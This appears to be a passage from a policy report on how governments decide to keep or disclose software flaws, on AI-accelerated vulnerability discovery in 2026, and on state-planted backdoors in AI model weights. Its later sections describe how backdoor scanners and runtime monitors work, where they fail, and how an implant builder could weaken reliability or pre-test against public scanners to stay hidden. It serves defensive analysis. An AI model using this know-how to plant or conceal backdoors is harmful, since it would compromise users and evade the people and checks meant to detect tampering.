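Rob Joyce, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, has said that the government discloses about 90 per cent of flaws. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that had passed through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the rest before the agency told them. If the 90 per cent figure applied to the new submissions of 2023, the government would have kept about three of them. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, made a compatible estimate in 2016 that the government was adding a handful of flaws a year to a stock of dozens.

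These estimates make a hoard of thousands of flaws unlikely. They are less useful for judging how dangerous the remaining flaws are, because a percentage gives a bug in an obscure printer the same weight as a way into every iPhone. The government could disclose 90 per cent of its flaws and still keep all the most powerful ones. Outsiders also cannot check the total that officials used to calculate the percentage.

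The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not know how many of the 39 disclosed flaws the vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is surprising, since the charter requires an agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the vendor. The board also has to predict, for each flaw, whether a patch will appear and how many people will install it. Without a record of what happened, its members have no systematic way to check their predictions.

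### Criticisms and the government's replies

Critics of the VEP have objected most to the flaws that the board never reviews. The US government exempts certain categories because of agreements with partners or the sensitivity of an operation, and it describes them only in a classified annex. The agency that holds an exempt flaw records it internally and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other board members learn how many exempt flaws each agency has, though outsiders do not. Knowing the number gives members some check on abuse, but they can't debate individual flaws.

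Agreements with partners can also limit what the government can disclose about flaws that do enter the process. An allied service may share a flaw on condition that the Americans keep it secret, and a company may sell access under a non-disclosure agreement. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The 2017 charter, which came after that case, still allows for private agreements that limit disclosure. An agency that would rather avoid a review therefore has a reason to buy a tool without its technical details.

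The NSA's role in the process also causes distrust. It runs the secretariat, which notifies the other agencies, keeps the records and writes the annual report, although it is also one of the main users of secret flaws. The government responds that the secretariat must be neutral and independent, that NSC staff coordinate the process, and that the official in charge of the process may have another agency run the secretariat. The NSA's defensive and eavesdropping branches are also both represented on the board. These safeguards are reasonable, but because the NSA keeps the records, other agencies may find it hard to tell whether it has submitted everything it should.

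Joyce defended the arrangement in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep finding and exploiting flaws of their own. He knew of many countries that kept every flaw they found, but of none that disclosed them all. He also opposed withholding every flaw, and pointed out that the board includes departments, such as State and Commerce, with wider interests than espionage.

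Joyce also argued, less convincingly, that American disclosures were unlikely to close the holes that adversaries use, because the government cannot see what adversaries are finding. Without that knowledge, it has no good grounds for thinking that the two sides find few of the same flaws. Researchers at the RAND Corporation and others have gathered some data on this overlap.

Joyce also predicted that journalists would write of "massive stockpiles" of flaws, and promised that annual reports would help to show that there were none. The 2023 report does not give the size of the stockpile, so it cannot help to show this. Joyce also accepted that the government must guard the flaws it keeps as carefully as the armed forces guard their weapons. The NSA had already failed to protect EternalBlue, a tool that leaked earlier in 2017.

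### Flaws a government makes itself

The VEP is for flaws that the government finds rather than creates, and much of the case for keeping some of them secret depends on this. The US government emphasises in the charter that it "has not created these vulnerabilities". It adds that even if it disclosed every flaw at once, others would remain for attackers to find. In the example, the firewall's manufacturer made the mistake and the hospitals were in danger before the NSA looked, so the agency leaves an existing danger in place by staying silent.

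A service that plants a backdoor cannot make this argument, because it created the flaw that puts users at risk. The service can also choose to leave the product alone, an option the VEP does not include. That option is especially important for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release.

The charter's definitions lead to the same conclusion. A service that builds a backdoor has not discovered a flaw. If the vendor helped to plant it, the charter would class it as publicly known because the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody outside the company had heard of it. The case is less clear if a spy on the vendor's staff planted the backdoor without management's knowledge. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified exceptions cover such operations.

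An American agency that found another country's implant would be in a more familiar position. If the model's developer didn't know about the implant, it would be a newly discovered weakness, and the agency would presumably have to submit it. The board would then decide whether to warn the developer or keep quiet, perhaps so that American agencies could watch who used the trigger or even use it themselves.

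For a service thinking of planting an implant, the useful part of the VEP is its list of considerations. The service can ask how many of its own citizens will use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the implant, whether it could achieve its aim by other means, and what a discovery would reveal about its methods. The commercial and international considerations are much more serious for an implant than for a flaw the government found. If it is caught, the government has to explain why it sabotaged a product that its own companies were selling or its allies were using, rather than why it did not warn anyone about a flaw.

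### Britain and China

Britain has a similar process, which GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, described publicly in November 2018. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and reviews any decision to keep a flaw at least once a year. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first and passes difficult cases to an equity board. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees the process.

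The British process gives a defensive official more authority than any has in the American one, but that official still works within GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises the intelligence agencies, has agreed to provide independent oversight of the process. Like the American process, the British one exempts some flaws, including those shared by a partner that has already done a similar review and those in products the vendor no longer supports.

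China's rules instead cover what companies must tell the state. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers generally may not publish details before a patch is available, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The state can therefore learn of a flaw before most of the people the flaw endangers. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, whose staff had found a very serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j and told the program's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

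An early report can help defenders, and the rule does not require anyone to give flaws to hackers. But in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports and found that some reach a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese groups were using more zero-days. The timing fits, although an increase in one year could have other causes.

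China has published nothing to show that its intelligence agencies face a review like the VEP. The closest evidence is a 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found that China's national flaw database, run by the Ministry of State Security, was unusually slow to publish some severe flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were exploiting. Recorded Future inferred that the ministry checked whether a flaw would be useful in its own operations before publishing it. If so, China does review flaws, but the intelligence service that could use them also decides when to disclose them.

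An outsider cannot assume that a Chinese commerce official would have any chance to object before a Chinese intelligence service tampered with a Chinese AI model. The service may secretly consult other ministries, though, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about harm to Chinese exporters.

### What AI does to the process

The VEP suits agencies that find flaws slowly enough to discuss them one at a time. Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, think AI will soon produce too many new flaws for that, and they call for changes to the American process in *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026). They recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell vendors about some flaws they considered especially dangerous, which was part of the reason for having a process.

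The board meets monthly and disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. If an AI system found 400 flaws for an agency in a month, experts from ten departments could not spend a week discussing each one. They might have to disclose whole classes of flaw automatically and debate only a few exceptional ones. The annual reassessment would also come too late if rival services with similar systems found the same flaws within weeks.

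The benefit of disclosure depends on someone writing and installing patches. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure should become a coordinated national and international effort that includes vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. It also highlights old, unsupported systems. Telling the vendor, the VEP's usual remedy, does little for these systems because there may be no vendor left to produce a patch.

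In 2026 AI companies began to find flaws that greatly interested the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

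Accounts of the pause differ somewhat. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that all three were observing the pause at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. They added that the NSA was considering further rules, under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and the NSA might get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

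In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the discoveries but did not mention a pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers.

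By then the government had taken one of the middle courses between silence and disclosure. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems were affected or what the discoveries were. This approach makes sense for a mathematical weakness, which no single vendor can patch. Users have to replace the algorithm, and they can start doing so without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. But even a general warning reveals to rival cryptanalysts that there is something to find.

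The reported rules would go well beyond the VEP. Under its charter, the US government is supposed to encourage private researchers to disclose flaws they find, in line with international standards. The NSA already takes charge of flaws in cryptography that it has certified or approved, but it must then submit them to the other agencies. Giving the NSA a right to see private discoveries first would be closer to China's reporting rule, particularly if the NSA could use a weakness before the other agencies had reviewed it. It is unclear from the reports whether the NSA would have to submit these findings to the Equities Review Board.

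Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast quoted by Geo News that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had taken a different position a few days earlier. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported responsible disclosure, with time to prepare defences, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article with approval in their statement, even while they withheld their own methods.

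The security expert Christopher Soghoian put the objection to the NSA's plans more bluntly, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that holds for cryptography, a Chinese model could find by January a weakness that an American model found in October. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so the weakness might not stay secret long enough for even the companies that discovered it to protect themselves.

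## How long an unused method stays secret

Saving a method for a better occasion makes sense only if the method still works when that occasion arrives. Axelrod and Iliev used the term "persistence" for the chance that an unused method will still work a year later, and they mostly had to judge it case by case. Later studies of zero-days allow a rough estimate of persistence for the years before AI could search for flaws on a large scale. The evidence on implants in a model's weights comes mainly from laboratory tests of scanners.

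### Zero-days before AI

The most useful figures come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in March 2017. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits belonged to a private research group they called BUSBY. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* noted that they did not say who had supplied the data. Ablon's slides for a conference talk with the same title as the report describe the group as a proxy for a nation-state.

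Ablon and Bogart found that more than half of the flaws had not become public. Averaging the lifetimes of only those that had would have underestimated how long zero-days last, so they used Kaplan-Meier analysis, a technique from medical statistics that estimates survival when many patients are still alive at the end of a study. They estimated an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

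In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws that the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87 per cent for a typical 90 days and 40 per cent for the whole 14 years.

The results imply different values for persistence. A loss of 5.7 per cent a year implies 0.94. An average life of 6.9 years implies about 0.87 if the risk is the same every year, and the losses in the first year and a half imply about 0.83. Part of the gap is probably due to the 5.7 per cent being a median over many intervals, which a few years of heavy losses barely affect. An owner with a single flaw to protect would be wise to use one of the lower figures.

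Even with a persistence of 0.87, a flaw has slightly less than an even chance of lasting five years. If a method needs three such flaws to work together, and each survives or fails independently, its chance of lasting that long is only about 11 per cent. If any one of the three is enough, the chance is 86 per cent. Ablon therefore advised attackers to keep several flaws for each software package and to build only short-term plans around a particular one. She found no characteristic that reliably distinguished long-lived from short-lived flaws, although she thought the data might have been too limited to show one.

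Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, pointed out that the study measures how often flaws become public, but a government also wants to know how often its rivals find them and keep them secret. That rate could be lower than the public one, because Russian or Chinese services may search different software, or higher, because the data omit flaws that rivals keep secret. The study also leaves out theft, and its 207 exploits came from one group and may not resemble the NSA's stock.

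A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery. They examined records of flaws in widely used products, including Chrome and Android, and counted those that more than one party had discovered. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported their first estimate, that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws in Android, Chrome and Firefox were rediscovered within a year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the study. The revised version of *Taking Stock*, from October 2017, put the overall rate at 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android.

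The RAND study tracked flaws that one group kept secret in the products of 64 vendors, and recorded a rediscovery only when it became public. Herr and colleagues studied a few products that many people examine at once, and counted any second discovery. Researchers who all examine the same browser will find the same flaw more often than researchers spread across 64 vendors' products.

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, perhaps because people were examining the same new code or using the same new technique. A flaw that goes unnoticed for its first few months may then be less likely to be found than the overall rate suggests. RAND's survival figures fit this pattern weakly, implying a loss of about 17 per cent a year at first and 13 per cent later.

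The 12.7 per cent cannot be converted into a yearly rate, because vendors usually patch a flaw once they know about it, which leaves little time for a second or third finder to appear. An intelligence service leaves its flaw unpatched for years. A persistence between 0.83 and 0.94 is therefore a fair reading of the RAND data for the period before AI, though the figure is probably lower for a product as closely examined as Android.

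### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to the model so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software. Rob Joyce, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, writes in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that the model found decades-old bugs in the Linux kernel and produced a working demonstration of an attack on the first try more than 80 per cent of the time (Joyce, 2026).

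Before 2026, the owner of an undisclosed software flaw could reason that if it had gone unnoticed for 15 years, it would probably stay unnoticed for longer. But that inference depended on the searchers staying much the same. An AI model that reads every part of an old program with equal care can find a flaw that human researchers missed because they thought that part of the code was dull.

Mozilla used Anthropic's AI model Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026). Slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues list 1,112 Firefox flaws from 2012 to 2016, or about 220 a year. If the two counts use similar definitions, one AI-assisted search found more flaws than were listed in an average year of that period. An intelligence service that was holding one of the 271 can no longer use it against anyone who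 installs the update.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives figures for software as a whole, which Markovic (2026) summarised in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Public disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI discovery let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google thought this was largely because people point AI agents at sensitive code. It also warned that public records undercount AI's discoveries, partly because online services often fix flaws without registering them.

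As a crude estimate, if the risk to each hidden flaw doubled along with the number of disclosures, a persistence of 0.94 would fall to 0.89 and one of 0.87 to 0.75. But disclosures are a poor measure of that risk, because they also depend on how much software exists and how carefully people report its flaws. More than 1,500 of the year's disclosures concerned AI-related software, much of which an older stockpile would not cover. The true fall could be much larger than estimated for a browser that its maker has just searched with Mythos, and close to nothing for an abandoned factory controller.

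Owners also have less time once somebody else finds their flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will cut its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Attackers now exploit disclosed flaws quickly. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group was exploiting it within four days of publication and five more within a week.

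Many machines will never receive the patches. Joyce listed industrial systems, old applications and devices whose makers no longer issue updates. A method may therefore keep working against a provincial water company long after it has become public, although criminals will be able to use it too. An intelligence service can't count on a foreign ministry's telephones going unpatched.

Discovery may slow again. Schneier on Security predicted in September 2026 that the number of newly found flaws would keep rising as models improve and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but it gave no date. The remaining flaws will then be the ones that the best available models could not find, and they could stay undiscovered for a long time, at least until a better model comes out.

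### Use it or lose it

If a stockpile is about to lose its value, its owners seem to have a reason to use it now. An online post written soon after the Mythos announcement, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, set out this argument along with several objections. It suggested that owners might see a short window before patches arrive and try to get as much as they can from their flaws, which would make the transition to safer software itself dangerous. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), a Google executive advising companies, likewise expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually but sees a "critical window of risk" on the way.

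Steve Blank's *Anthropic Mythos* predicts that intelligence sources will stop producing as vendors patch the flaws they depend on. It says that some of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that states had built over decades, but identifies none of them. Without an example, this is a guess about what states have stockpiled.

The post's first objection is that AI may not be finding the flaws that services value most. Google's risk ratings offer some support. Google rated 39 per cent of AI-discovered flaws low risk and 58 per cent medium, which leaves about three per cent for anything higher, roughly the same share as for other flaws. AI is therefore increasing the number of serious discoveries mainly by increasing the total, and the most valuable flaws in a stockpile could still be safe from discovery. However, Mythos found severe flaws in operating systems and browsers, which are the products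 a service would most want to break into.

Outsiders cannot settle how long an unused flaw stays secret because they don't know what is in the stockpiles. A service with access to a strong AI model can partly test this by running the model on the target software to see whether it finds the flaws the service already holds. The service can then use the flaws that the model finds easily and keep the rest. A service without such access has to guess, and may be more tempted to use its flaws early.

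The second objection is that a large difference between ordinary and exceptional occasions can still justify waiting. Axelrod and Iliev's model makes this idea somewhat more precise. The table uses their ordinary die and an uneven one whose faces are worth 1 to 32, and sets stealth at half of persistence throughout.

| Persistence | Lowest face worth acting on, ordinary die | Lowest face worth acting on, uneven die | Value lost by acting on every roll of the uneven die |
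|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Under 0.1% |

When the stakes vary, an owner should still pass up the smallest opportunities after persistence has halved from 0.8 to 0.4, but now loses very little by acting early. The benefit of waiting also depends on a major opportunity coming soon. At a persistence of 0.4, a flaw has about a one per cent chance of lasting five years, so saving it for a war that may be a decade away makes no sense. Under the model, the owner should therefore lower the threshold for using a flaw, which is a much smaller change than emptying the stockpile at once.

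The post's third objection is that services expect to find new flaws with AI, so they may care less about losing old ones. This is a good reason not to panic, but it also weakens the case for restraint, because a service that can replace a flaw in a week loses no more than a week's work if the flaw is exposed, and may as well use it on a minor target. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI, so attackers have begun to benefit too.

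Replacement flaws may not stay easy to find. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that vendors could use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, leaving too few for the agencies that depend on them. A service that expected this would have more reason to keep the remaining flaws secret. AI could therefore strengthen or weaken this incentive, depending on whether attackers or vendors are first to search a given product with the better model.

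There is little sign so far of a rush to use stockpiled zero-days. According to Markovic, Google saw attackers exploit an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight a month in 2025. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a report for The Record, quotes Google's researchers as attributing the growth in exploitation to quick attacks on serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The increase in zero-days could reflect some early use of stockpiles, new discoveries or better detection. Google can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and the best methods are the hardest to notice, so it could have missed a modest rush by skilled services.

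### Scanning a model for an implant

A vendor cannot use a patch to remove a weight implant from copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But the implant can be discovered for as long as those copies exist, because anyone can scan them without alerting the service that planted it.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described one such scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026). It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it write, repeating this with 510 different settings. The models often reproduced whole training examples, including the trigger.

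The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output and puts them before ordinary questions. When a string is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become less varied and differ from those it would otherwise give. The scanner ranks the candidates by these three signs and tests whether any of the top ten markedly changes the model's behaviour. Fragments of a trigger often work, so the scanner does not need to find the exact one. In one small model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

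Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had prepared themselves. The scanner caught 36 (88 per cent) of the 41 models whose trigger made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 18, so anyone screening thousands of models would want a larger test.

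The scanner works best on backdoors that resemble those in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say the scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. It could miss a trigger that depends on context, and an adversary might train a backdoor not to respond to inputs that nearly match its trigger. Microsoft added that the scanner may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. Its final step measures how similar the answers are and how vulnerable the code is, which suits the two tests but might not detect an implant that quietly gave worse advice to one ministry.

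Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) independently tested the memorisation on which the scanner depends. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored themselves had memorised the examples. They proposed another detector, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour because the ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger.

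One of the backdoors built by Haselhorst and colleagues responded only to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger stood out sharply from ordinary ones, and related prompts about the books stood out slightly, which would give an investigator a clue. The method also ranked relevant prompts well above chance for backdoors that other people had built, though it did less well on one triggered by an arbitrary marker. The researchers tried to defeat their own detector by training a backdoored model to resemble the clean one, but they could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, the method needs a trustworthy clean model to start from and test prompts fairly close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

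A third approach is to monitor the model while it is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to distinguish, almost perfectly, the moments when a test backdoor was about to act from normal ones. They might not do so in a different model or against an adversary who had prepared for them. Such monitoring threatens an implant in use more than a dormant one, so it would reduce stealth more than persistence.

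### The TrojAI programme

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency under the US Director of National Intelligence, to find hidden backdoors in finished AI models. The programme had outside teams build detectors, then tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing power but was more successful on larger models.

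In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly, ranking every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, so the effect is not general.

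A spy may not need a backdoor that works every time. If thousands of people in a target country use a model every day, a backdoor that works a third of the time could still be valuable. Someone planning a backdoor could therefore give up some reliability for a better chance of keeping it hidden.

False alarms were a persistent problem for the teams. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can mistake these for deliberate triggers. Detectors also tended to fit the peculiarities of each round. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the main test data. This makes an implant harder to hide, because its owner has to evade all of the detectors.

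Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that need further work. They consider large language models an unsolved security problem because the number of possible inputs is so great and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme also found no sure way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. Even a discovered backdoor might therefore partly survive a clean-up, which could give its owner some comfort.

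### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical argument that no practical scanner can find some backdoors. It calls a backdoor "undetectable" if no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. A search through every possible input might still find the backdoor, but it would take too long to be useful.

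The first result applies to any model, provided that the investigator can only send it inputs and read the outputs. The backdoor activates when the input carries a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An investigator without the key has practically no chance of finding such an input, however many they try. This guarantee does not hold against people who can inspect the model's internals, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

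The second result holds even against investigators who have the weights and the training data. It shows that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in the random numbers used for training while otherwise following the prescribed procedure. The proof covers only certain simple systems that learn from randomly chosen features of the data. It does not show that a large language model could carry an implant undetectable in the same sense, or that a service would know how to build one.

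Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found in some widely used cryptography in 2026 are a reminder that such assumptions can fail. A careful builder could probably choose a signature scheme those weaknesses do not affect, but could not be certain it would stay secure for decades.

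### What persistence to assume

The old range of 0.83 to 0.94 is too optimistic for a zero-day in software that vendors now search with strong AI models, and nobody has published a measured replacement. The old range remains plausible for products that few people examine, with or without AI.

No range is justified for how long an implant in a model's weights would stay secret. If the implant resembled the fixed-output backdoors in the Microsoft test, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of escaping a single scan. Scanning might hardly reduce the chance of escape for an implant like the weak backdoors that defeated some TrojAI detectors. These results describe one scan of a backdoor that researchers planted for testing. How long an implant stays secret also depends on how many people scan the model each year, which methods they use and how well the builder prepared. There are no confirmed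 cases of state implants from which to estimate any of this.

A service could narrow the range for its own implant by testing it against every public scanner before release, but it could not test against scanners that other governments keep secret or that researchers have yet to invent. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, so an implant that passes every test in 2026 can still be inspected, unchanged, with the methods of 2030. A planner who intends to wait should therefore assume that persistence will fall each year.

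## What the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 leaks cost

RAND's estimates of how long a zero-day stays secret leave out theft. Large thefts from two American agencies became public within a year. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA, and in March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files from the CIA under the name Vault 7.

### What the Shadow Brokers released

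On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account offered to auction tools stolen from the "Equation Group", the security company Kaspersky's name for the NSA's hackers, and posted a free sample. The security expert Bruce Schneier judged the sample genuine in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, relying on an analysis by the researcher Nicholas Weaver. It contained much of the NSA's software for planting implants in firewalls, along with eight apparent exploits for products from Cisco, Fortinet, a Chinese manufacturer and others. Weaver found nothing in it newer than 2013. Cisco had not known about one of the flaws in its products, but it had patched several others years before, so the sample was partly out of date, at least against customers who had installed the updates.

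More releases followed over the next year. *Security Breach and Spilled Secrets Have Shaken the NSA to Its Core* (Shane, Perlroth and Sanger, 2017), a New York Times article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, describes the damage in detail. The group had obtained three complete toolkits for getting past firewalls and into Windows and Linux computers. It also had files from an operation against SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, a manual for an older system for attacking Windows, and some slide presentations.

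None of the files the Shadow Brokers leaked dated from after 2013, which relieved the officials assessing the damage, but old tools can still be in use. Some NSA veterans saw projects they had worked on for a decade shut down because the group had published the implants they relied on.

Fifteen months into the investigation, officials did not know whether a hacker, an insider or both had taken the files. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* lists two other possibilities: somebody broke into a server the NSA used for launching attacks, or an NSA employee left the tools on a remote computer by mistake. Emptywheel's *18 USC 793e in the Time of Shadow Brokers and Donald Trump* quotes a later explanation from two former senior officials, Sue Gordon and Eric Rosenbach, who wrote that employees of the hacking unit had taken tools home in two separate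 incidents and that the Shadow Brokers eventually got some of those tools. The slides and complete toolkits fit this explanation better than a mistake during an operation, because someone launching an attack would have no reason to put a slide presentation on a server.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The most harmful release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, a tool that used a flaw in Windows to spread from one computer to others on the same network. The Washington Post investigated the tool's history the following month, and several outlets relayed its findings. The NSA had used EternalBlue for about five years. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, a former official called the amount of intelligence it produced "unreal", and another feared that a target might discover the tool and turn it against the Department of Defense. SC Magazine reported that some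 staff thought EternalBlue so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier inferred from the dates that the NSA found the flaw EternalBlue exploited after the government's disclosure process began in 2010. If so, officials should have weighed the danger to American users, but he could not tell whether they had, or whether they had ever reconsidered the flaw. The 2017 charter for the process called for yearly reviews, but it was issued after EternalBlue had leaked.

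EternalBlue kept working through years of use, so it must have had high stealth in the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's timing model. A tool with stealth of 0.4, the figure in the earlier examples, would have only a one per cent chance of surviving five years of constant use. The NSA lost EternalBlue to theft rather than through use, and it was probably right to think that each further operation carried little risk of losing the tool.

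Once the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The warning meant giving up the NSA's own method, but this was sensible because the agency could no longer keep the flaw secret and could at least let Microsoft act first. However, officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, according to the Post's reporting as relayed by Malware News, and many users had not installed the patch when the tool came out.

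On 12 May attackers used a modified version of EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017), and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. In June a second program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and destroyed data. Shane and colleagues report that attacks with the leaked tools led hospitals in Pennsylvania, Britain and Indonesia to turn patients away, and that tens of thousands of employees at the food company Mondelez lost all their data. They also report that FedEx said an attack on a European subsidiary had cost it $300 million.

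The NSA's share of the responsibility is hard to determine. NotPetya also spread with passwords it stole from infected machines, so it would have done some damage without the leaked tool. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry and three months before NotPetya. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, users would have had five years to install the patch and fewer would have been vulnerable. But the agency would have given up five years of what a former official considered extraordinary intelligence, and nobody outside the government can compare that loss with the benefit of earlier patching.

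### What Schulte took from the CIA

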